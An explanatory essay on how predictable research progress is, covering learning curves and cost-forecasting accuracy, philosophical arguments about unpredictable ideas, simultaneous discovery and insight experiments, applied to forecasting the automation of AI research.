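# How predictable research progress is, and what that means for forecasting the automation of AI research

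## What research progress is and what it means to predict it

Research aims to find out something nobody yet knows, or to make something work that did not work before. Progress can be a new theorem, a drug that cures a disease, or a battery that stores more energy per kilogram. People try to forecast it because they have to commit money, construct buildings and pass laws years before the results arrive. Some forecasts work well, such as those of the price of a manufactured good, which often follows a learning curve and falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Forecasters can extend such a curve with a known error, but they have no comparable method for predicting when a new idea will arrive.

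That gap now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) research, because several AI companies want AI systems to do the work of AI researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. If the plan works, AI could improve much faster than it does now. Predicting when this will happen, or how fast AI will then improve, requires forecasting research, which can mean several quite different tasks.

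### Five things to predict

Take a faster way of training AI models as the example. Training is the stage in which a model learns from a very large set of examples, and it uses an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. A forecaster could try to answer any of these questions:

| Target | Question about faster training | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | What will the new method consist of? | A description |
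| Whether | Will anyone find a method that halves the compute needed, before 2030? | A probability |
| When | In which year will it come? | A date, or a probability for each year |
| How much | By what factor will it cut the compute? | A number with a range |
| Average pace | How fast does the compute needed for a given performance fall, all methods taken together? | A yearly rate |

Being able to predict one of these does not mean being able to predict the others. The second *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), estimates that training efficiency improves by roughly 2 to 6 times a year on average. A forecaster who knows only that figure can predict that within a year developers will match today's best model with between a half and a sixth of the compute, and she has a fair chance of being right. But she can say almost nothing about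 what the new method will be. It could be a better filter for the training data, a different network architecture, or many small changes that the company never discloses. Bengio and colleagues similarly report that experts expect large advances by 2030 if the inputs keep growing, but that researchers "cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge".

Conversely, a researcher whose small experiment worked last week may know quite well what her company is about to find, yet be no better than anyone else at predicting the field's average pace.

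### Process improvement and insight

Part of the reason is that progress comes from two kinds of work, process improvement and insight. Process improvement makes a known product or procedure cheaper or better through many small changes, each measured soon after it is made. For example, an engineer might rewrite a slow piece of training code and see it run 4% faster. An insight is an idea that nobody had before and that makes a problem solvable.

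Most research mixes insight with process improvement. Bengio and colleagues describe a sharp jump in AI models' ability to add large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. Making the models larger had not, by itself, gradually improved this ability. The insight was the idea of prompting models this way, which takes one sentence to state. Developers have since trained models to write out their reasoning by default and let them reason for longer, and much of that work is closer to process improvement. A chart of test scores over the whole period would show one rising line, without showing which gains came from the original idea and which came from later tuning.

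### Probability forecasts and calibration

A forecast of an uncertain event should give its probability. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. A forecast of a quantity should give a forecast interval, which is a range and the probability that the true value will fall inside it. For example, "between a sixth and a half of today's compute" is incomplete without a probability, such as 90%.

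Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often things happen. About one in five of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 20% occur, and her 90% intervals contain the true value about nine times in ten. A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. If the six-years-in-two speed-up happens, that will not prove either a 20% or an 8% forecast wrong, though the 8% forecast will score worse. Calibration alone also does not make forecasts useful. If one project in ten succeeds, a forecaster who gives every project a 10% chance is calibrated, but her forecasts do not help anyone choose between projects.

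Full automation of AI research would be unprecedented, so no forecasters have a record of predicting similar events. The best available check is their record on other questions, and how well that record indicates their accuracy on this one is a matter of judgement.

### Uncertainty about a rate and the randomness that remains

A forecast can be wide for two reasons, and evidence affects them differently. The forecaster may not know how fast things generally happen, or she may know this and still be uncertain because the outcome depends partly on chance.

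Suppose two forecasters want the probability that a certain insight arrives within two years. Both use a hazard rate, which here is the chance that the insight arrives in the next year if it hasn't already. Anna knows that the hazard rate is 50%, so her forecast is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. Ben has little evidence and thinks the rate is equally likely to be 30% or 90%. Those rates imply probabilities of 51% and 99% over two years, which average to 75%, so his forecast is the same as Anna's.

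Two years pass without the insight. Anna's forecast for the next two years is still 75%, because she has learned nothing about the rate. A field with a 90% hazard rate would go two years without the insight only 1% of the time, so Ben now puts 98% on the lower rate, and his forecast drops to 52%.

More data on past discoveries would help Ben but not Anna, who already knows the rate exactly. Even so, the insight arrives within a year half the time and takes more than five years one time in thirty-two. Only evidence about this insight, such as a promising early experiment, could narrow her range.

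The efficiency estimate ranges from 2 to 6 times a year largely because of limited knowledge. Bengio and colleagues call such estimates highly uncertain because data on the key indicators are scarce. Better records could narrow the range to exactly 3, for example, but a particular year might still bring 2 or 5.

### How AI research is done

In outline, an AI research project runs from an idea to code, then to a small experiment, a large run and an evaluation. For example, a researcher suspects that removing near-duplicate texts from the training data will help a model learn faster. She, or an AI system, writes the code. She trains a small model twice, with and without the change, and compares the results. If the gain looks real, the company may include the change in its next large training run. Bengio and colleagues say the main stage of such a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds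 of thousands of specialised chips. The company then tests the finished model, and the results lead to new ideas.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides AI research by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, choose among ideas and decide who gets how much compute. Research engineers write and debug code, keep runs from crashing and look for efficiency gains. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has made a much more detailed list of over sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective.

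The three inputs that matter most for what follows are researchers' labour, experiment compute (the computing power spent on testing ideas) and training compute (the computing power spent on training the final model). Data is also an input. According to Bengio and colleagues, research and development takes up most of AI companies' compute spending, so a company that wants to test more ideas at once needs more chips as well as more people.

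AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, in part or in full. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage of research. Toner and colleagues define full automation as the point at which AI systems drive the entire process. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is partial automation, because people at the company still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

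Counting automated tasks is an unreliable way to place a company on this range, because the tasks change. Chan and colleagues expect human work to shift towards checking that AI systems designed and ran the experiments correctly. Epoch AI adds that future systems might make progress in ways entirely unlike human research, in which case a list of human tasks would leave out the work that mattered.

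### How to measure capability and speed

Forecasts of automation lean on a handful of measures. The best known is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pays professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success, in essence

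P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, P is one half. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the remainder.

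The number measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI model works, and the model usually finishes much sooner than the human would. The tasks are tidy, with clear criteria for success, and the professionals come to them without background, as a new hire would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

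The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error of plausible size moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The doubling time could still change if stronger human testers did the harder tasks, a bias the reanalysis could not test.

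The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more ground. It combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one scale, by a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two benchmarks called WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. Between 140 and 150 points a model's expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

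A ten-point gain on a benchmark may not mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another. If that is right, a claim that AI is improving "twice as fast" depends partly on the scale used.

A compute multiplier, which has more concrete units, is an improvement in method that gives the same result as multiplying training compute by some factor. For example, a method that reaches the old performance with half the compute is a multiplier of 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all the accumulated multipliers. Bengio and colleagues report that the training compute of the largest models has grown about 5 times a year. Combined with efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times a year, this means effective compute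 has grown 10 to 30 times a year.

Acceleration is the current pace of AI progress divided by its pace in an earlier reference period, so it depends on which period is chosen. METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic at about 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the reference period as March 2024 to October 2025, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as the twelve months before October 2025.

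Labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of human researchers, is normally larger than the speedup in overall progress. Cotra considers a case where the pace of overall progress doubles while training compute grows no faster than before. Better methods must then supply all of the extra progress, so compute multipliers must accumulate perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding these methods takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product, so with experiment compute unchanged, labour uplift must be the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9. The equal weighting is an assumption, and the required uplift would be larger if experiment compute mattered more than labour.

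Direct measurements of uplift need a baseline too. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two AI models. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older model, Opus 4.6, reached in eight. That is a 1.8x uplift over people who already had a capable AI model, so the uplift over working without AI could be quite different.

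## Learning curves and the forecasting of manufacturing costs

The best-tested forecasts of technical progress are those for the cost of manufactured products, which falls mostly because of process improvement. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell steadily as its manufacturer built more. Researchers have since found a similar pattern in products as different as transistors, beer and polyester fibre, and call it Wright's law or the learning curve.

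### Two laws that are hard to tell apart

Under Wright's law the cost c of making one more unit depends on Z, the number of units ever made:

c = aZ^(−w)

Here a is the cost of the first unit and w sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The cost typically falls by 20% per doubling, so 2^(−w) = 0.8 and w ≈ 0.32. The two-hundredth aeroplane then costs 80% as much as the hundredth, and the four-hundredth 64% as much.

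A rival rule ignores production and looks only at the calendar. Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every couple of years. In its generalised form, Moore's law is the rule that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each year:

c = c₀e^(μt)

where c₀ is today's cost, t is the time in years and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. A drift of −0.10 is a fall of roughly 10% a year.

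Under Wright's law, costs fall only as cumulative production grows, whereas under Moore's law they fall over time regardless of production. The two laws still give almost the same forecast for most products, because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls at a constant rate of about 7% a year, as under Moore's law. More generally, if cumulative production Z grows as e^(rt), Wright's law makes the cost c proportional to e^(−wrt), so the drift in log cost is −wr.

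Estimates of drift made with and without production data can agree very closely. For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated that w was 0.38 and that the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, which together imply a drift of −0.1209. The drift they calculated from prices alone was −0.1213.

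Cumulative production grows very evenly, which makes the laws harder to tell apart. Every year adds to the total, but even a good year adds only a small part of it. If yearly production grows 10% a year with a volatility of 10%, the growth of cumulative production has a volatility of only about 2%, according to an approximation derived by Lafond and colleagues.

### How accurate the forecasts are

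Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on the costs of 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of records. The six were Wright's law, Moore's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a law in which cost depends on the industry's annual production, and two combinations. They tested each law by hindcasting, which means fitting it to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with the costs that followed.

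Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The more complicated laws did no better. One that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Lafond and colleagues later repeated the comparison of the two leading laws on 51 products and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. It also had an unfair advantage, because they gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

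Knowing which law is best does not tell a forecaster how wrong she is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for Moore's law and tested the answer on 53 technologies. They treat the cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where y is the logarithm of the cost and n is a random shock whose typical size is the volatility, K. The shocks do not cancel out. If a shortage of materials keeps the price up this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price.

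The forecaster averages the yearly changes over m past years to estimate the drift, then extends it τ years ahead. Her error has the variance

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. Each coming year adds one, with variance K², so τ years add τK². The second term comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. Extending it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. More past data shrinks only the second term. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so drift error adds more variance than future shocks when the forecast looks further ahead than the records go back.

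For a product with a drift of −10% a year, a volatility of 10% and 15 years of past data, the median forecast for ten years ahead is e^(−1), or 0.37 of today's cost. The variance on the logarithmic scale is 0.01 × (10 + 100/15) = 0.167, so the standard deviation is 0.41. Going 1.96 standard deviations either way gives a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.82 of today's cost.

| Assumption about the product | 95% interval for cost in ten years (today = 1) |
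|---|---|
| The forecaster knows the drift exactly | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| She estimates the drift from 15 years of data | 0.17 to 0.82 |
| The shocks are also autocorrelated | 0.13 to 1.07 |

Most of the width would remain even if she knew the drift exactly. She also has to estimate the volatility, which widens the middle interval slightly, to between 0.15 and 0.88. The example is fairly typical. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster tend to have higher volatility, and their fitted line gives a volatility of just under 10% for a product whose cost falls 10% a year.

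The last row of the table allows for autocorrelation, meaning that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. Shocks then accumulate faster, and the interval becomes wide enough to include the possibility that costs don't fall at all. Farmer and Lafond needed this correction because, with independent shocks, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as those they observed. They got a good match by setting the strength of the autocorrelation, θ, to 0.63, the value in the table. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only about 0.25, so the larger value may be compensating for other faults in the model.

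In their hindcasts, Farmer and Lafond usually based each forecast on just six years of prices. They made every forecast the records allowed, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391. With autocorrelation included, the errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, and their distribution had the predicted shape. Longer records improved the forecasts about as much as expected if each technology's drift stays constant. Beyond 11 years ahead, there were signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to check.

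When the typical error of a cost trend is known, forecasters can attach probabilities to future costs. Using 33 years of solar panel prices, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They had evidence from dozens of other products that their method gives reasonably reliable probabilities.

### Why costs fall so regularly

It is not obvious why thousands of separate factory decisions should add up to a smooth curve. In 1986 the economist John Muth proposed an explanation in which improvement is a random search. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) describes and extends his model.

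Imagine an engineer who tries out new ways of doing one step in a factory. Each new way has a cost drawn at random between 0 and 1, and she adopts it only if it is cheaper than the current one. If the current cost is c, a trial succeeds with probability c, and a success halves the cost on average. Early on, successes come easily. As the cost falls they become rarer, and each further halving takes about twice as many trials as the last. The average cost after t trials is

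c = 1/(1 + t)

so it is 1/10 after 9 trials, 1/20 after 19 and 1/40 after 39. If engineers make trials in proportion to the number of units they produce, this is Wright's law with w = 1.

That would be a 50% fall per doubling, much faster than most real products manage. McNerney and colleagues slow it down by letting the parts of a product interact. In their model a change to one component alters the costs of d components, counting itself, and the engineer keeps the change only if those d costs fall in total. For a change to pay off, several random draws have to turn out well together, which happens less and less often as the costs get lower. The result is

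w = 1/(γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. With γ = 1, a product whose components don't affect each other (d = 1) gets 50% cheaper with each doubling. At d = 3 the fall is 21%, close to the typical figure, and at d = 5 it is 13%. The total number of components makes no difference to the long-run rate. A product with a thousand loosely connected parts can improve faster than one with ten parts that all depend on each other.

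The model also explains why some cost curves fall smoothly and others fall in jumps. When several components are equally slow to improve, together they come to make up most of the cost, and an improvement to one of them barely changes the total. But if every way of changing one component affects three others, while the rest are easier to change, that component gradually comes to dominate the cost. In simulations of such a design, the total cost hardly moved for long stretches, then dropped sharply when a trial finally improved that component.

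The engineer still cannot predict which trial will succeed or what the cheaper method will be. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, make the same point about real energy technologies, whose unit costs can be predictable even when the innovations that lower them are not.

The regularity depends on conditions that manufacturing often meets but research often doesn't. Engineers search for improvements many times, so luck averages out. They can quickly measure the result of each change, so they know which changes to keep. The product has many separate parts that they can improve without redesigning the whole. The goal also stays fixed, since a watt of solar capacity is the same product at any price. When the goal shifts, the record is harder to interpret even if engineers keep making progress. Farmer and Lafond give the example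 of television sets, whose quality improved so much that their price is a poor measure of progress.

Some AI research meets these conditions. An engineer who speeds up training code by 4% sees the result the same day and can try something else the next. But an insight that is needed only once provides no repeated trials to average over. AI capability also has no unit of measurement as stable as the watt. INET Oxford, where Farmer and Lafond did much of this work, is starting a programme to forecast how AI capabilities improve, which should eventually provide evidence on how well the method works for AI.

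Some indirect evidence supports the model's suggestion that design complexity affects the speed of learning, though it does not test the formula w = 1/(γd). Experts are poor at predicting what a new technology will cost, but they can judge fairly reliably how complex its design is and how much each installation has to differ from the last. Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts for such ratings, converted them into learning rates using data on older technologies, and compared the resulting forecasts with the past costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 paper that recommends the approach, reports that the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

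### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Way and colleagues say that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies, so most have no falling trend to extrapolate. They give the example of carbon capture, whose costs have not declined at all in 50 years of commercial use.

Learning doesn't guarantee a falling cost, because something else can push the cost up at the same rate. Coal is the clearest case. Farmer and Lafond report that its price has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Mining technology improved enormously over that time, but miners used up the easiest seams first, and the improvements went into reaching coal that was harder to get at. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that anyone can plot a product's cost against its cumulative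 production, while Wright's law is the further hypothesis that the plot follows a power law, which it doesn't for coal.

The cost of nuclear power has risen by a factor of two or three since the first commercial plants, by Farmer and Lafond's estimate, while the price of solar panels has fallen by a factor of more than 2,000. Part of the reason may be that the goal shifted toward safer plants, which cost more. Nuclear plants are also large, site-specific projects, which limits repetition and the sharing of lessons between countries. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) note that South Korea seems to be an exception to the global rise, which suggests that how a country builds its plants matters as well as the technology.

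These failures expose a weakness in the hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power and crude oil. They selected technologies using each one's whole record, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which would keep improving. The good results therefore apply to technologies with a lasting downward trend in cost, and forecasting is harder than the hindcasts imply for someone who picks a technology after only six years of falling costs.

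Selection also happened earlier, when researchers decided what to record. Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost data they could find in the literature, including data on many chemicals from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Lafond and colleagues, who used much the same database, warn that it probably has a strong sample bias. People are more likely to collect and publish a long series of costs for a product that did well.

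Even a genuine trend can break, and some of the 53 technologies did change course partway through. Farmer and Lafond kept these breaks in the data, so the measured errors include their effect. Breaks of the usual size and frequency did not ruin the forecasts. This is reassuring about ordinary disruptions to an industry, but it is little evidence about a kind of break that none of the 53 technologies went through.

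### Later tests

The energy transition has since provided a harder test. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) checked past cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some of the forecasts came from experts and others from Wright's and Moore's laws. The forecasts based on the two laws had medians closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often.

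Nevertheless, the cost of almost every technology fell faster than either the experts' forecasts or those based on the laws. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the whole energy sector, driven by government policy and by social and market forces. If so, the errors had a common cause, and the six technologies provide much less evidence than six independent cases would. The team cautions that the study covers one period and a set of related technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary of the study by the climate research centre CMCC.

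Way and colleagues tested Wright's law by using earlier data to forecast past costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen. For the first three, most of the later costs fell inside the forecasts' 95% intervals. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the cost record was short and volatile, but their intervals were suitably wide.

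Way and colleagues also looked at 2,905 projections, from the large computer models that inform climate policy, of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and the largest was below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, that reduced the cost to about a fifth of its starting level, while the average projection implied about three quarters. The modelling teams did not intend the projections as forecasts, which partly excuses the error. But many such models set a minimum cost or limit how fast solar power can spread, and actual costs had already fallen below several of those minimums. At least in this case, the simple curve would have done better without the constraints the modellers added.

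A hindcast of Wright's law normally uses actual production, but a real forecast has to predict production too. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a tested method for doing this. Its 90% interval for the energy that solar power will supply in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold range, or four doublings. If cumulative production were equally uncertain, a 20% fall in cost per doubling would make the highest cost forecast 2.4 times the lowest, before allowing for random shocks.

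The forecaster also has to decide what counts as the same product. Atouife and Jenkins show how much this can matter with two types of electrolyser and the same 20% learning rate throughout. The newer type stayed more expensive than the Western version of the older one when they assumed that producing either type lowers the cost of both, but it eventually became cheaper when they assumed that each type's cost falls only with its own production. This happens because a small starting total doubles quickly. Going from 24 to 96 gigawatts of installed capacity is two doublings and cuts the cost by 36%, while going from 1.5 to 24 gigawatts is four doublings and cuts it by 59%. For a new technology, forecasters cannot tell from past costs which assumption is right.

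### Whether production causes the fall

The data described so far don't establish that growth in production causes costs to fall. Wright's law is often taken to mean that it does, because people learn by making things, and that a government can therefore lower a product's cost by buying more of it. But a lower price attracts more buyers, so falling costs could be causing the growth in production. Or production could be growing over time while costs fall separately, because of advances made elsewhere.

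The cause of falling costs matters little to a forecaster who expects business as usual, but it matters a great deal to anyone planning to speed up the decline. Suppose a cost has been falling 10% a year, and a government doubles the growth rate of cumulative production. If production causes the whole fall, the cost should now drop by nearly 20% a year. If production causes none of it, the cost will keep falling 10% a year, and the government will have bought a lot of equipment early, at a high price.

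Wartime production can separate the two explanations, since the war, rather than falling prices, drives demand for tanks. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used American production of a very large number of military products in the Second World War as a natural experiment. In the published version (2022), they conclude that growing production experience and outside technical progress mattered about equally. On that split, the government in the example would see costs fall by about 15% a year.

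Even the half that comes from production may not all be learning in the everyday sense. Ilzetzki studied American aircraft plants in the same war and found that large orders did raise productivity, but mostly in plants that were already short of capacity. Managers there improved production methods, gave work to outside firms and fought absenteeism because they had no other way to meet the orders, which Ilzetzki calls "learning by necessity". Building larger units can also cut costs. Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects*, found that they could explain the costs of power-generating technologies better by separating these savings from those due to learning.

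A learning curve combines several causes whose relative importance can change, and cumulative production is partly a proxy for the effort people put into improvement. In computer chips, for example, the research effort behind Moore's law grew greatly while the trend stayed steady. A forecaster who extends such a curve assumes that effort will keep growing much as it did before, even if she has no figures for it.

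## Why the arrival of a new idea is hard to predict

Luck averages out over the many small improvements behind a cost curve, but not when a problem needs a single new idea. In that case, the forecaster's only data are the years in which nobody had the idea. Some philosophers have argued that logic alone makes new ideas unpredictable, and psychologists have tested whether people can sense when they are about to have one. Statistics also limits prediction, because even a forecaster who knows the exact odds has to give a very wide range of dates.

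### The argument from logic

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of the logical argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories such as Marx's that claim to have found laws of history. The core of it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
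3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, uses Thomas Malthus to illustrate why new ideas are hard to predict. Malthus predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. He could not account for later methods of growing food because nobody knew them yet.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Popper defended it briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a physicist could state next year's theory today, and explain why it is right, she would already have the theory. Popper accepted that this was not a proof. According to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he said that he had developed a separate proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.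 He published it in 1982.

Suppose a computer will finish a long calculation on Friday. It cannot give its own result on Monday, because that would take a faster method, and with a faster method it would have finished on Monday. A more powerful computer may well have the answer on Monday. But human knowledge as a whole has no outside predictor like this, because a theory that anyone works out today is already part of human knowledge.

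The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed the argument in his book *After Virtue* with a story he credits to Popper. A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The man describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it later.

MacIntyre limits the claim to radically new concepts. A flying machine does not count, because anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two, as Jules Verne did. He also distinguishes a rational prediction from a guess that happens to come true.

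MacIntyre's second argument, from mathematics, is weaker. In the 1930s the logician Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre concludes that no program could pick out even some of the statements that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. That doesn't follow, because mathematicians can write only so much in ten years, and a program could in principle check every possible proof up to that length. In practice the search would take far too long, and a program that found a proof this way would have made the discovery itself. But a program could also estimate the probability that each open statement will be proved in that time, and Church's theorem doesn't rule that out.

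### What the argument leaves open

These arguments rule out predicting what a new idea will be, but not predicting whether or when it will come, or how much difference it will make. MacIntyre's forecaster cannot describe the wheel without inventing it, but he can predict that somebody will find an easier way to move heavy stones and estimate how likely this is within ten years.

Popper accepted that economists, for example, can predict that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. MacIntyre accepted that scholars can explain why some periods had more discoveries than others, even if nobody could have predicted the discoveries themselves.

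The argument is stronger when nobody has yet asked the question. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while studying electrical discharges in glass tubes. A forecaster in 1890 could not have predicted when X-rays would be discovered, because she had no description of them or their possible uses. At most she could have predicted that physicists would make some unexpected discoveries. A mathematician forecasting when a famous conjecture will be proved has a much easier task, because she knows exactly what the proof has to establish.

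One of MacIntyre's examples is of this easier sort. He says nobody could have rationally predicted Alan Turing's theorem, on which much of computer science rests. But the mathematician David Hilbert had publicly asked the question in 1928, and Alonzo Church and Turing answered it independently in 1936, within months of each other. A logician in 1930 could not have described the imaginary machine Turing used in his proof, and she might have guessed the wrong answer, as Hilbert did. But she could reasonably have expected somebody to settle the question within a decade or two.

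### Simultaneous discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "multiples" for similar discoveries made by scientists working independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz both developed calculus in the seventeenth century, and Carl Wilhelm Scheele, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier all have some claim to the discovery of oxygen in the eighteenth.

Multiples, in which people independently make the same discovery at about the same time, can be used to test whether the date of a discovery is at all predictable. If a discovery depended on one person's unrepeatable insight, two people would hardly ever make it within a few years of each other after centuries in which nobody did. Frequent multiples suggest instead that an idea comes within reach once certain tools and earlier results exist. Suppose a discovery has a constant hazard rate of 5% a year. After the first person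 makes it, the chance that someone else independently makes it within a year is only about 5%. If multiples are much more common than that, the hazard rate must have been unusually high around the time of the discovery.

This test has several problems. Once the first discoverer publishes, most other researchers give up or never start, so historians can see short gaps between discoverers but rarely long ones. The discoveries may also not be quite the same. For example, Priestley isolated oxygen but explained it with a theory that Lavoisier rejected.

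Some ties will also happen by chance. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, imagined a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, about 368 apples go unpicked, 368 have one hand on them, 184 have two and 61 have three, so there are three times as many pairs as triples. Merton's list of 264 multiples contained 179 pairs and 51 triples, a similar ratio of 3.5 to 1. Chance could therefore produce roughly this pattern of ties, provided that the discoveries were all already possible to make.

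Multiples, where two or more people independently make the same discovery, are decent evidence that discoveries depend on earlier ones. They are only weak evidence that anyone could have predicted when the discoveries would happen. A forecaster would need to recognise in advance that a discovery was ready to be made, and historians recognise this after two people have already made it.

The date a new idea will arrive is also uncertain for reasons unrelated to new concepts. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, an outline of the book, lists MacIntyre's three other sources of unpredictability: people cannot be sure what they will decide, rivals take advantage of each other's ignorance, and accidents happen. In research, a funder may cancel a programme, a company may hide a result, or the one person with the right background may fall ill.

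### Whether people can feel an idea coming

A researcher might still sense that she is getting close, and if so, forecasters could ask her. *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) tested this with small puzzles. In one, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the question is when they cover half of it. People who start calculating from day 1 make little progress, but the answer, day 59, is obvious to anyone who thinks of working backwards from the end.

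In the first experiment, 19 volunteers provided usable data on ten puzzles. Five required a single idea, like the lilies puzzle, and the other five required several steps, such as moving discs between pegs under fixed rules. Every 15 seconds, when the experimenter made a click, the solver marked a line running from "cold" to "hot" to show how close the solution felt. Ratings rose more gradually on the multistep puzzles, though the difference was modest.

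The second experiment compared insight problems with school algebra. Students had four minutes for each problem. Their ratings climbed over the last minute before a correct answer on algebra, but hardly rose on insight problems until the answer came.

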